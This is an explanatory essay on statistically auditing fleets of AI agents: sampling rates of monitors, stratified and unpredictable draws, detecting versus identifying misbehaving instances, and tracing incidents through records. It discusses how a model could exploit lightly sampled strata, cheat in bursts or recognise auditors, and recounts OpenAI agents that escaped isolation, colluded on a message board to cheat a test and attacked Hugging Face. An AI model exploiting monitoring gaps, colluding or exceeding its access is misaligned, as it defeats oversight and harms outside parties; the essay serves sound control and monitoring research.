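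Anthropic samples prompts and completions, so each item is one exchange in which the model reads its context and responds, rather than a whole transcript. An agent's run may contain hundreds of these exchanges. If misbehaviour is visible in 300 exchanges of one run, a 0.2% sample has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The monitor on Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, which usually repeats the earlier steps of an agent's run, so one late exchange can reveal much of what came before. This probably explains why, according to ai.rud.is, about half of all tokens (the word fragments that models process) from agent scaffolds reach that monitor at some point, even though its highest sampling rate is 25%.

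The rates matter for Anthropic's argument that the risk from its own models is low. In thezvi's summary, one part of that argument is that a model would have to think about serious misbehaviour so much before succeeding even once that Anthropic would catch it at least once. This relies on repeated attempts to raise at least one alarm. It looks reasonable for coding agents on a common scaffold, where about a dozen visible attempts would be enough. In traffic sampled at 0.2%, the model could make hundreds of attempts and still have a fair chance that no monitor reads any of them. thezvi also worries that real misalignment might look too much like the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

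ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, though the post leaves unclear exactly which incidents it means. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity evaluations shows what such a rate would mean in practice. A letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, refers to 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed and three incidents that it found. A random 0.2% of those runs would be 282, and the chance that they included any of the three is 0.6%. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to draw about 89,000 runs, or 63% of the total. With so few incidents in so many runs, a full search was the only sensible method. Even a full search has imperfect recall, and the letter asks whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no other incidents.

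The rates may already be out of date. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models.

### Whole instances or transcripts from every instance

Some instances run for weeks, work through many tasks, and produce a separate transcript for each. The operator can pick instances at random and read everything they did, or pick transcripts at random from all instances. The two designs can take the same amount of review but have very different chances of detecting misbehaviour.

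Suppose a fleet has 10,000 such instances, each producing 1,000 transcripts a month, and one instance misbehaves in 300 of its transcripts. The operator can read 100,000 of the ten million transcripts, or 1%. If it reads every transcript from 100 randomly chosen instances, it has a 1% chance of including the misbehaving one. If it instead reads a random 1% of all transcripts, it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of the 300 that show misbehaviour.

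On average, both samples contain three bad transcripts. When the operator draws whole instances, that average consists of a 1% chance of finding all 300 and a 99% chance of finding none. For an alarm one is enough, so it is better to spread the reading across the fleet. How much better depends on how often the bad instance misbehaves:

| Bad transcripts from the one bad instance | 1% of instances | 1% of transcripts |
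|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

Reading an instance's full history helps when no single transcript looks wrong. If an instance copies half of a password in one task and the other half in another, an examiner may need both transcripts to recognise the theft. A 1% sample of transcripts has about a one in 10,000 chance of including both, while a 1% sample of instances has a 1% chance. An operator can get some of the benefits of both methods by sampling transcripts from every instance and then reading the full history of any instance whose transcript looks odd. This fails if the sampled transcripts all seem normal.

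### Sampling risky work more heavily

To take a *stratified sample*, the operator divides the fleet's work into groups called strata, for example by team, model version or level of access, and draws a separate random sample from each. One purpose is to make sure that small groups are included. If one team accounts for 1,000 of the software company's million transcripts, an ordinary random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing nothing from that team.

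The operator can also sample some strata at higher rates because misbehaviour there is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 50,000 of the million transcripts come from instances with access to production systems, and the company can afford to examine 10,000 transcripts in total. It could draw 1% of everything, or it could spend 9,000 on the high-access group (18%) and 1,000 on the remaining 950,000 (about 0.1%). If there are 30 bad transcripts, the chance of drawing at least one depends on where they are:

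| Where the 30 bad transcripts are | 1% of everything | Weighted towards high access |
|---|---|---|
| High-access group | 26% | 99.7% |
| Everywhere else | 26% | 3% |

Whether to weight the sample depends on how much the company trusts its judgment about which jobs are risky. If nearly all serious harm requires production access, the weighted sample is far better. But the example of the colleague's password in the configuration file came from an ordinary bug-fixing job, which a company might well have classed as low-risk.

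Anthropic weights its rates this way. Its 25% rate for tool calls that might have an impact is 125 times its rate for other traffic with signs of tool use. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend looking for warning signs when failures are rare, because purely random audits would take too long to find one. They want some audits to remain random or stratified so that the company can follow trends. This is sound advice, because if auditors pick the fifty most suspicious projects and ten fail, nobody can conclude that a fifth of all projects would fail.

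Unequal sampling rates also mean that raw counts from different strata can't simply be added together. A bad item found in traffic sampled at 25% represents about four in the whole stratum, while one found in traffic sampled at 0.02% represents about 5,000. An operator that found five bad items in the first stratum and one in the second would estimate a total of about 5,020, nearly all of them in the second. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends mostly on a single discovery, but reporting "six cases" would be much more misleading.

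An audit cannot detect any misbehaviour in a stratum with a sampling rate of zero. By thezvi's account, Anthropic leaves out steps that involve no tool calls, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. He objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the user, and proposes that every output should have at least a small random chance of examination. Anthropic could reply that a plan does no harm until the model acts on it, usually through a tool call that a monitor may see. That reply doesn't cover persuasion, because the user may be the one who acts. Sampling at a rate of 0.02% takes few resources and gives the operator some chance of learning that its theory of what is safe was wrong.

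### Keeping the draw unpredictable

All these calculations assume that, within a stratum, a bad transcript is as likely to enter the sample as a clean one. Suppose the software company examines every job whose number ends in 00, and instances can see their job numbers. If an instance misbehaves only in other jobs, the audit will never catch it, even though the company truthfully reports that it examines 1% of its transcripts. The same problem arises if audits always take place at night or the monitor reads only the start of each run.

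The safest method is to store every transcript and draw the sample with a random number generator after the runs have ended. An instance then can't discover whether it will be audited when it acts, because the sample hasn't been chosen yet. This method requires more storage and delays the audit until it is too late to block the action.

An instance can't predict which transcripts a random draw will select, but it may know how heavily the operator samples each kind of work. It may be able to tell from its tools and scaffold that it is in a lightly sampled stratum. If an instance chooses where to misbehave, the operator can count only on the lowest sampling rate among the strata where that instance could do harm. In the weighted example above, that rate is 0.1%, although the company examines 1% of its transcripts overall.

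Anthropic acknowledges a problem of this kind in a passage that thezvi quotes. It says that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It adds that its models did not mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This is mildly reassuring, but a model planning to exploit a gap would have a strong reason not to mention it. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

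The same principle applies to audits of people. Bodkin and colleagues propose that staff not learn that auditors are looking at their project until the auditors decide to hold a meeting. The meeting must then take place too soon for anyone to catch up on what they failed to understand. Auditors may normally drop a project if the advance evidence looks good, but they must go ahead with any audit chosen at random. Otherwise, a series of reasonable-looking exceptions could make the sample no longer random.

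### How long repeated audits take

Continuous sampling can be judged by how long misbehaviour lasts before an examiner sees it. If the operator samples transcripts at rate s and recognises each bad one in the sample with probability r (the recall), the first detection comes after an average of 1/(s × r) bad transcripts. At a sampling rate of 0.2% with perfect recall, that is 500 bad transcripts. An instance that misbehaves ten times a day would go undetected for 50 days on average, or 62.5 days with 80% recall.

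*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) works out detection times for a related problem. In it, a central service called the Provider keeps a register of AI agents and decides which of them may contact each other. An attacker who took over the Provider could make it break its own rules. Users can test it with requests whose correct answer they know. For example, an auditor registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and checks whether the Provider lets them communicate.

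Let α be the chance that the Provider cheats on any given request, q the chance that a check detects cheating when it occurs, and m the number of checks in each audit cycle. The chance of detection in one cycle is

1 − (1 − αq)^m

which is the sampling formula again, with α in place of p and q in the role of recall. If a new cycle starts every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is δ divided by this chance.

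Laws and colleagues use four checks per cycle, perfect detection and a δ of 15. At those settings, a Provider that cheats on 10% of requests has a 34% chance of being caught in each cycle and goes undetected for about 44 seconds on average. One that cheats on 1% goes undetected for more than six minutes on average. To have a 90% chance of surviving one minute of audits, a Provider would have to cheat on less than about 0.7% of requests. The auditor can shorten these times by checking more often. To be 99% sure of catching a Provider that cheats on 1% of requests within an hour, it needs a cycle about every 31 seconds.

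These times are short because test requests take few resources and a program can check the answers immediately. Neither is true of auditing transcripts. The analysis also assumes that checks are independent, which an attacker could exploit by cheating in bursts. Suppose the Provider cheats on every request during a random 10% of cycles and behaves correctly in the rest. It still cheats on 10% of requests, but all four checks in a cycle now succeed or fail together. The chance of detection per cycle drops from 34% to 10%, and the expected time to detection rises from 44 seconds to 150.

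An attacker that could recognise the auditor would do even better. Laws and colleagues assume that the Provider cannot tell auditors from ordinary users, and concede that otherwise it would behave well whenever it was tested. They advise auditors to use the same software and network settings as everyone else, imitate realistic patterns of use, and randomise the timing and content of their checks.

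## Detecting that some instance failed versus identifying which one

An operator can have good evidence that some instance in its fleet misbehaved without knowing which one. Suppose the software company runs 10,000 instances in a day and its monitor gives each a suspicion score. A few instances misbehaved, and their scores tend to be higher than the rest. If they are much higher, the company can find the bad instances at the top of the list. If they are only slightly higher, many well-behaved instances will outscore the bad ones by chance, but the fleet may still have noticeably more high scores than it would if every instance had behaved well.

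Internet service providers have the same two problems. They monitor large numbers of servers, very few of which are faulty at any time (Gao and Stoev, 2018, *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*). Detection means finding out whether any server is faulty, and identification, which Gao and Stoev call support recovery, means finding out which ones are.

### One hypothesis or ten thousand

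Let the scores of sound instances follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An instance's *p-value* is the chance that a sound instance would score at least as high. A score of 2.33 has a p-value of 1%, and a score of 4.42 has a p-value of about 5 in a million.

The *global hypothesis* is that every instance in the fleet is sound. If the company rejects it, it can conclude that at least one instance misbehaved, which is all the alarm promise requires. To identify the culprits, the company has to test 10,000 separate hypotheses, each saying that one particular instance is sound. If it accepted a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting each one, it would accuse about 500 sound instances a day.

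Suppose 140 instances score above 2.33, where a sound fleet would have about 100. That count has a standard deviation of about 10, so a surplus of 40 is very unlikely to be chance, and the company can be confident that something is wrong. But about 100 of the 140 are probably sound, so if the company picks one of the 140 at random, it will accuse a sound instance more than two times in three.

### Testing the whole fleet at once

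The simplest test of the global hypothesis uses only the smallest p-value. Among 10,000 instances, some p-values will be small by chance, so the company divides its acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of instances. This is *Bonferroni's correction*. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million, which corresponds to a score above 4.42. The test is suited to detecting a single glaring failure. It ignores scores below the cut-off, so a hundred instances that all score 3 would not trigger the alarm.

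Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) over all the instances. A sound instance contributes 2 on average, and the total for 10,000 sound instances fluctuates by about 200. One instance with a score of 6 contributes about 41, which is too small to distinguish from that fluctuation. Many slightly raised scores, however, can together change the total enough to detect.

The table gives each test's chance of raising the alarm in a fleet of 10,000, with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent scores.

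| What went wrong | Smallest p-value | Fisher's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 instance scores 6 higher on average | 95% | 7% |
| 16 instances score 3 higher on average | 74% | 25% |
| 100 instances score 2 higher on average | 57% | 94% |

An operator rarely knows in advance which row it will be in. *Higher criticism* is a compromise that counts moderately high scores without fixing beforehand how high they have to be. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1976 with a story that Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic measures the surplus in standard deviations:

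HC(α) = √N × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The psychologist's result comes to −0.43. For the software company's 140 instances with p-values below 1%, it comes to +4.0.

Tukey used the single level α = 5%. Donoho and Jin take the largest value of HC(α) over a whole range of levels, because nobody knows where the surplus will be. To calculate it, a program

1. sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest;
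2. compares the share i/N with the i-th smallest p-value, using the formula above;
3. keeps the largest result, usually looking only at the smaller half of the p-values.

A program that searches many levels for a surplus will often find a small one by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than the 2 that Tukey suggested. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated the thresholds for between 1,000 and 125,000 tests. The threshold is about 4.7 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 10 for 1%. These thresholds are high because a single very small p-value can produce a huge result. Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/N. Its thresholds for the same two rates are about 3.2 and 4.0, and they hardly change with the number of tests.

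The modified version is better at finding a diffuse surplus, but it would usually miss a single instance with an extreme score. A score of 6 has a p-value of about one in a billion, far below 1/N, so the instance only raises every later count by one. An operator that uses this version should also run the Bonferroni test and split its acceptable false-alarm rate between the two tests.

In the last row of the table, the modified version would raise the alarm at least three-quarters of the time, more often than the smallest p-value but probably less often than Fisher's sum. Its advantage over the smallest p-value grows in a larger fleet. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which 1,000 had scores raised by 2, and the higher criticism values were well separated from those of a million sound tests. With the same numbers, Bonferroni's correction would raise the alarm only about 39% of the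 time.

The surplus is easier to see among more extreme scores, because high scores are rare in both groups but much rarer among sound instances. In the example with a million tests, about 477 more scores than usual lie above 2, where the count has a standard deviation of about 149, so the surplus is 3.2 standard deviations. Above 3.3 the surplus is only 96, but the standard deviation is 22, so the surplus is 4.4 standard deviations.

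### Naming instances without too many false accusations

Bonferroni's correction also works for identification. The company accuses an instance if and only if its p-value is below 5 in a million. The chance that it accuses any sound instance is at most 5%, because the chances for the individual instances add up to no more than that. This argument doesn't require independent scores, and Gao and Stoev use it to prove results that hold under any dependence.

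The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* allows some false accusations so that the company can identify more of the bad instances. The company sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/N, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then accuses the instance with that p-value and every instance with a smaller one.

Suppose the five smallest p-values among the 10,000 are 3, 8, 12, 19 and 60 in a million. With Bonferroni's limit of 5 in a million, the company can accuse only the first instance. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 in a million, so it can accuse the first four, assuming that no later p-value meets its limit.

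If the scores are independent, this procedure keeps the average share of sound instances among those flagged, called the *false discovery rate*, at or below 5%. Because this is an average over many uses, any one list may contain a much higher share. When every instance is sound, any flag is false, and the chance that the procedure flags any instance is at most 5%.

Which method is better depends on what follows an accusation. If the company only stops the instance and has someone read its transcript, a false accusation loses some work, and it would make sense to tolerate a false discovery rate of 20% or more. If the company plans to tell a customer that a particular instance stole data, it should use the Bonferroni correction and then check the evidence itself.

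Neither method guarantees that the company will name every bad instance. If bad instances score only 2 higher on average, Bonferroni's correction has about a 0.8% chance of naming each one. A company could honestly report that its chance of making any false accusation is below 5% and still miss nearly all the misbehaviour.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Donoho and Jin use a model that shows how strong the evidence has to be for detection. Of N instances, about N^(1−b) are bad, where b lies between 1/2 and 1, so a larger b means fewer bad instances. Scores average 0 for sound instances and √(2r ln N) for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The difference between the averages is the *shift*, and it grows with r. In a large fleet the highest sound score is close to √(2 ln N), so at r = 1 a typical bad instance scores about as high as the highest-scoring sound one.

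As N grows, detection becomes either almost certain or no better than guessing, depending on which side of a *detection boundary* r lies. Detection is possible if

r > b − 1/2, for b between 1/2 and 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − b))², for b between 3/4 and 1

Earlier work, notably by Yuri Ingster, had established this boundary for tests designed with b and r known. Donoho and Jin's main result is that higher criticism reaches it without requiring either value.

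The formulas follow from counting the scores above a cut-off of √(2q ln N). Ignoring slowly growing factors, about N^(1−q) sound instances exceed it, and that count fluctuates by about N^((1−q)/2). About N^(1−b−(√q−√r)²) bad instances also exceed it. They are detectable if their exponent is larger than that of the fluctuation. The best choice is q = 4r, which puts the cut-off at twice the shift and gives the condition r > b − 1/2. If r is above 1/4, twice the shift is higher than almost any sound score. Raising the cut-off beyond the highest sound score doesn't help, so the best choice is then q = 1, which gives the second formula.

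Identifying the bad instances requires a higher r than detecting that some exist. To name most of them with few false accusations, the company needs a cut-off that most bad instances exceed, which requires q < r. The N^(1−q) sound instances above the cut-off must also be few compared with the N^(1−b) bad ones, which requires q > b. Both conditions can hold only if r > b.

To identify every bad instance without flagging any sound one, the company needs the lowest bad score to be above the highest sound score. The highest sound score is about √(2 ln N), and the lowest bad score is about √(2(1 − b) ln N) below the bad instances' average. The shift must exceed the sum of these two distances, which requires r > (1 + √(1 − b))².

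*Five Shades of Grey* (Gao, 2019) compares these boundaries and adds boundaries for two mixed goals. Bonferroni's correction reaches the boundaries for the goals that allow no false accusations, and Benjamini-Hochberg reaches those for the goals that allow a small share of accusations to be false. The goals are easy to confuse. Gao points out that an earlier paper gave r = 1 as the boundary for exact identification, when it is the boundary for naming *most* of the bad instances without a false accusation.

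For N = 10,000 and b = 0.7, about 16 instances are bad. The third column of the table gives the shift at each boundary, in standard deviations. The fourth is calculated directly for a fleet of this size, with error rates of 5%. In that column, "detect" means a 95% chance of an alarm from the smallest p-value, "most" means naming nine in ten bad instances on average, and "all" means a 95% chance of naming all 16.

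| Goal | Boundary for r | Shift at the boundary | Shift by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that some instance is bad | b − 1/2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Name most, small share of false accusations | b | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Name most, no false accusation | 1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Name all, small share of false accusations | (√b + √(1 − b))² | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Name all, no false accusation | (1 + √(1 − b))² | 6.6 | 7.1 |

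The order of the goals is the same in both columns, but the boundary for detection is far too low for this fleet. At a shift of 1.9, the Bonferroni test would raise the alarm only about 14% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong. Higher criticism would do little better, because the expected surplus is at most about 0.6 standard deviations at any cut-off. The practical gap between detection and exact identification is therefore a factor of about two in the shift, not the three and a half that the limits suggest. The gap is still large, since at a shift of 3.5, where an alarm is nearly certain, Bonferroni's correction identifies fewer than three of the 16 on average.

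The gap depends on how many instances are bad. The next table gives the shifts at the boundaries for different numbers of bad instances, again for N = 10,000.

| Bad instances | Detect | Name most, small share of false accusations | Name all, no false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 | near 0 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

More bad instances make detection easier and complete identification harder, as with the alarm promise and the every-instance promise. If only one instance is bad, the boundaries for detection and identification coincide, because the company can notice the failure only from one extraordinarily high score, and that score also identifies the instance. So, at least when each instance is scored separately, detecting a failure without being able to identify the instance is mainly a problem when there are many faint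 failures.

In the table, higher criticism has a clear advantage over the smallest p-value only when around 100 of the 10,000 instances fail faintly. The smallest p-value's detection boundary is then a shift of about 1.3, well above the optimum. With 16 bad instances, the boundary is 1.94 for the smallest p-value and 1.92 for higher criticism, a negligible difference. With 10 or fewer, the two methods have the same boundary.

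An operator can increase the shift by scoring several transcripts from each instance and averaging the scores. If the transcripts' random errors are independent, averaging m of them reduces the noise by a factor of √m. Gao and Stoev show that at b = 3/4, or 10 bad instances in 10,000, naming most of the bad instances takes 3 times as many observations as detecting that there are some, and identifying them exactly takes 9 times as many. If ten transcripts per instance were enough for detection, the operator would need about 90 for exact identification. Averaging only works if a bad instance shows signs of misbehaviour in most of its transcripts, because a single forbidden login would be hard to see in an average of 90.

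Donoho and Jin's model gives every bad instance the same shift. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the detection boundary to signals of unequal strength and to scores that aren't normally distributed. When every signal is a common strength times a random factor, the largest value that factor can take determines the boundary. Exact identification depends on the faintest bad instance, since the company has to name that one too. Variation in signal strength therefore further widens the gap between detection and exact identification.

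### Where the calculations can go wrong

The boundaries are limits for very large N, and some become accurate only slowly as N grows. Donoho and Jin (2004) consider b = 1/2 and r = 0.05, where higher criticism should succeed once N is large enough. Even with ten billion tests, the expected surplus at the theoretically best cut-off is about 2.3 standard deviations, slightly less than the 2.5 or so that chance alone tends to produce at some cut-off in the range. For other goals the limits can be quite accurate. In an example from genetics, Gao found that a direct calculation required only about 7% more subjects than the limit formula. Gao still recommends the direct calculation for planning, and an operator should do the same.

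A more serious difficulty is that the p-values are correct only if the company knows how sound instances score. Suppose a new kind of task raises every sound instance's score by 0.1. About 5,400 of the 10,000 instances then score above zero instead of the expected 5,000, and the standard deviation of that count is only about 50. Higher criticism applied up to the 50% level would show a surplus of eight standard deviations, and Fisher's sum would be nine standard deviations too high. The false-alarm rate of the Bonferroni test would rise only from 5% to about 8%. A small error in the assumed scores therefore most distorts the tests that are best at detecting many faint failures.

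Donoho and Jin ran into this problem with real data in their 2015 review, which applies higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two kinds of leukaemia. They adjusted the scores using the mean and spread of the data, because the theoretical distribution often fits such data badly. The resulting p-value for all the tests together was about 0.00005. They then shuffled the data at random 1,000 times to remove any real effect, and compared the original result with the shuffled ones. This gave a p-value of about 0.01, which is still fairly strong evidence but 200 times larger than the first figure.

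An operator could adjust its monitor's scores to the fleet's own average in the same way. But if most of the fleet starts misbehaving, the average rises too, and the adjustment hides the problem. The operator can avoid this by comparing the scores with those of a large set of transcripts known to be sound. An instance's p-value is then roughly the share of reference transcripts that score at least as high. For a p-value of 5 in a million, the operator would need at least 200,000 reference transcripts, and few people could read that many carefully. The modified version of higher criticism needs fewer, because it ignores p-values below 1/N. Any bad transcripts that slip into the reference set make high scores look more normal than they are.

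Dependence between instances causes similar errors. If one confusing instruction reaches 500 instances and raises all their scores, the number of high scores fluctuates far more than it would if the scores were independent. The thresholds for higher criticism are then no longer valid, and the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires conditions on how the scores depend on one another. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds if each instance's p-value is valid on its own.

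All these methods also start from a single number for each instance. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, warns that reducing complicated data to one number can lose information, so the detection limit calculated from those numbers may not be the true limit for the original data. Scoring transcripts carries this risk. If the monitor gives the same score to a clumsy but harmless run and a careful theft, no test on the scores can tell them apart, though someone reading the transcripts might.

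### Checking many instances with one test

The one-instance case changes if the operator can score several instances together. In *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (1943), the economist Robert Dorfman proposed using *group testing* to screen army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes the blood of several recruits and tests the mixture. If the test is negative, none of them has syphilis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each recruit in that group separately.

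With a perfectly reliable test that works on a pool of any size, one check of all 10,000 instances shows whether any of them is bad. To be sure of identifying a single bad instance, the company needs at least 14 checks, because 13 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2^13 = 8,192 possibilities. Fourteen are enough if it checks half of the instances, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on.

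If 16 of 10,000 instances are bad, there are about 2^168 possible sets of 16, so identifying the right one takes at least 169 tests. Dorfman's simpler scheme would test 400 pools of 25. At most 16 pools would test positive, and testing their members individually would take at most 400 more tests, for a total of up to 800. That is far fewer than the 10,000 needed to test every instance separately, but up to 800 times as many as the single test needed to detect that something is wrong.

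Anything that all the instances in an AI fleet use can serve as a pooled check. If all their traffic leaves through one network exit, a single record at that exit can show that some instance contacted a forbidden address. Similarly, the software company can look for logins to the colleague's account at times when the colleague was away. One such login reveals that some instance in the fleet misbehaved. The missing jobs that exposed one of Anthropic's agents were the same kind of signal.

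Repeated halving is harder to use on instances than on blood samples, because a laboratory can store a sample and retest it, while an instance may make a forbidden connection only once. The company could move half the fleet to a second network exit and wait, but it would learn nothing until the instance misbehaved again. Dividing the fleet beforehand works better. If 100 exits serve 100 instances each, the first forbidden connection narrows the search from 10,000 instances to 100, and the company can then search those instances' logs.

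Pooling works best when instances that behave properly never produce the signal, as with a password that no instance has any reason to use. For a quantity that varies in normal use, pooling dilutes the signal. Suppose the amount of data each instance sends in a day has a standard deviation of about 10 megabytes. If one instance leaks data and sends 60 megabytes more than its average, its own record is six standard deviations too high and stands out. The total for 10,000 independent instances has a standard deviation of about 1,000 megabytes, so the same leak raises the total by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

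Pooling g instances shrinks one bad instance's signal by a factor of √g. The leak would be 1.2 standard deviations in a pool of 25 and 0.6 in a pool of 100. Several bad instances in the same pool are easier to detect than one, but not by enough to make up for a large pool. If 16 of the 10,000 misbehaved, each would have to send about 200 megabytes more than usual to give the company a 95% chance of noticing the change in the total, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With separate records for each instance, about 35 megabytes each would be enough.

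Giving a monitor model 25 transcripts in one prompt is also a form of pooling, and it could dilute the signal in a less predictable way. The monitor might recognise a forbidden login as easily as it would in a single transcript, or overlook it among the other 24 runs. An operator should measure recall on such batches before relying on them, because recall measured one transcript at a time may be higher than recall on batches.

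## Tracing a failure to an instance from the records

Monitor scores are often too weak to identify the instances that misbehaved, but an operator with good records may be able to identify them without the scores. Suppose the software company's account server logs a sign-in with the colleague's password at 14:03:07, while the colleague is on holiday. The company now knows that something happened, but to find out which of the month's million runs did it, it has to match that entry to its other records. Each missing record leaves more runs that could have done it.

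### What the records have to contain

Each run needs a unique identifier, assigned by the operator, that survives a crash or restart. If a restarted run gets a new identifier, one transcript may show an instance finding a password and another may show the instance using it to log in, with nothing to connect the two.

The identifier also has to appear in records that the instance does not write. If the network equipment logs it with every connection, the company can look up which instance contacted the account server at 14:03:07. This only works if each instance has its own network credential. If instances share a credential, the log shows only that one of them signed in, and the company has to use the time to narrow down which one it was.

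The length of the list then depends on the clocks. Suppose runs start at a steady rate all month and last half an hour, so about 700 are under way at any moment. Suppose also that each instance sends a command over the network every five minutes on average. The last column assumes that a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript.

| What the company can match to the login | Suspects | Reading time |
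|---|---|---|
| Run identifier in the network log | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Time of each network command, accurate to the second | about 3 | 30 minutes |
| Time of each network command, clocks up to 30 seconds apart | about 130 | 21 hours |
| Start and end of each run only | about 700 | 116 hours |
| Start and end only, clocks up to 10 minutes apart | about 1,160 | 190 hours |
| Date only | about 34,000 | 5,700 hours |

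A text search may make most of this reading unnecessary. If the instance typed the colleague's user name, searching for that name would quickly find the login. The search would find nothing if the instance ran a script that read the name and password from the configuration file without displaying them, or if that part of the transcript is missing.

An instance may also hand part of its task to a *subagent*, another instance that it starts. If a subagent logged in, its transcript shows the login but may not show the reason, because the parent wrote its instructions. Without a recorded link to the parent, the company couldn't tell which of about 700 runs that could have started the subagent actually did, or which other subagents had received the same instructions. Each subagent's record should therefore include its parent's identifier.

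### How OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard tracing becomes when several of these records are missing. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found each other on a message board that one agent had improvised inside Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

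Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. It cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had earlier warnings. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to agents using an earlier message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reported. They had enough information to stop the evaluation without identifying a particular agent. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights in it. They took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response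 did not yet see how much the communication between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A third alert, on 19 July, again led to ExploitGym, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The two companies found the connection the next day, a week after the attack ended, when they compared records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

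### Sorting participants from bystanders

It took several more weeks to find out which agents had taken part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

The investigators had to start with the names the agents gave themselves. The agent that started the main message board signed its messages PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task chose a similar name. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was a name. Account names were little help, because many research workloads had shared the same Artifactory credential by design until OpenAI began withdrawing it in early July. To connect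 a message with an agent, the investigators therefore looked for the transcript that showed the agent writing it.

OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 of the messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

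OpenAI instead searched its ExploitGym transcripts for the message board's location and found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Another random sample of messages indicated that this enlarged set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Tracing a sample of acts back to the suspects is a good check for any operator, because a list of suspects alone does not show which instances are missing from it.

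Some agents on the board did not join the attack. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before it began, however, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. The number of culprits depends on the written definition of misbehaviour. There are about 1,200 if unauthorised communication counts, and about 700 if only the attack does.

The agents also divided the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest, another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others handed out assignments. Wijk and colleagues followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that began with a single coordinator. No official parent-child link would have shown this, because the agents gave each other orders through a channel that OpenAI had not provided, instead of the built-in feature that lets some agents delegate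 work.

Arora told The Indian Express that no agent looked suspicious on its own and that the danger emerged only in the group. This seems overstated, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But no single transcript would have shown that hundreds of agents were working together, or who had organised them.

### Relying on AI readers

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 150 hours for a transcript of three million tokens, so 1,300 of that length would take nearly a century of working time. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand. This took about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript.

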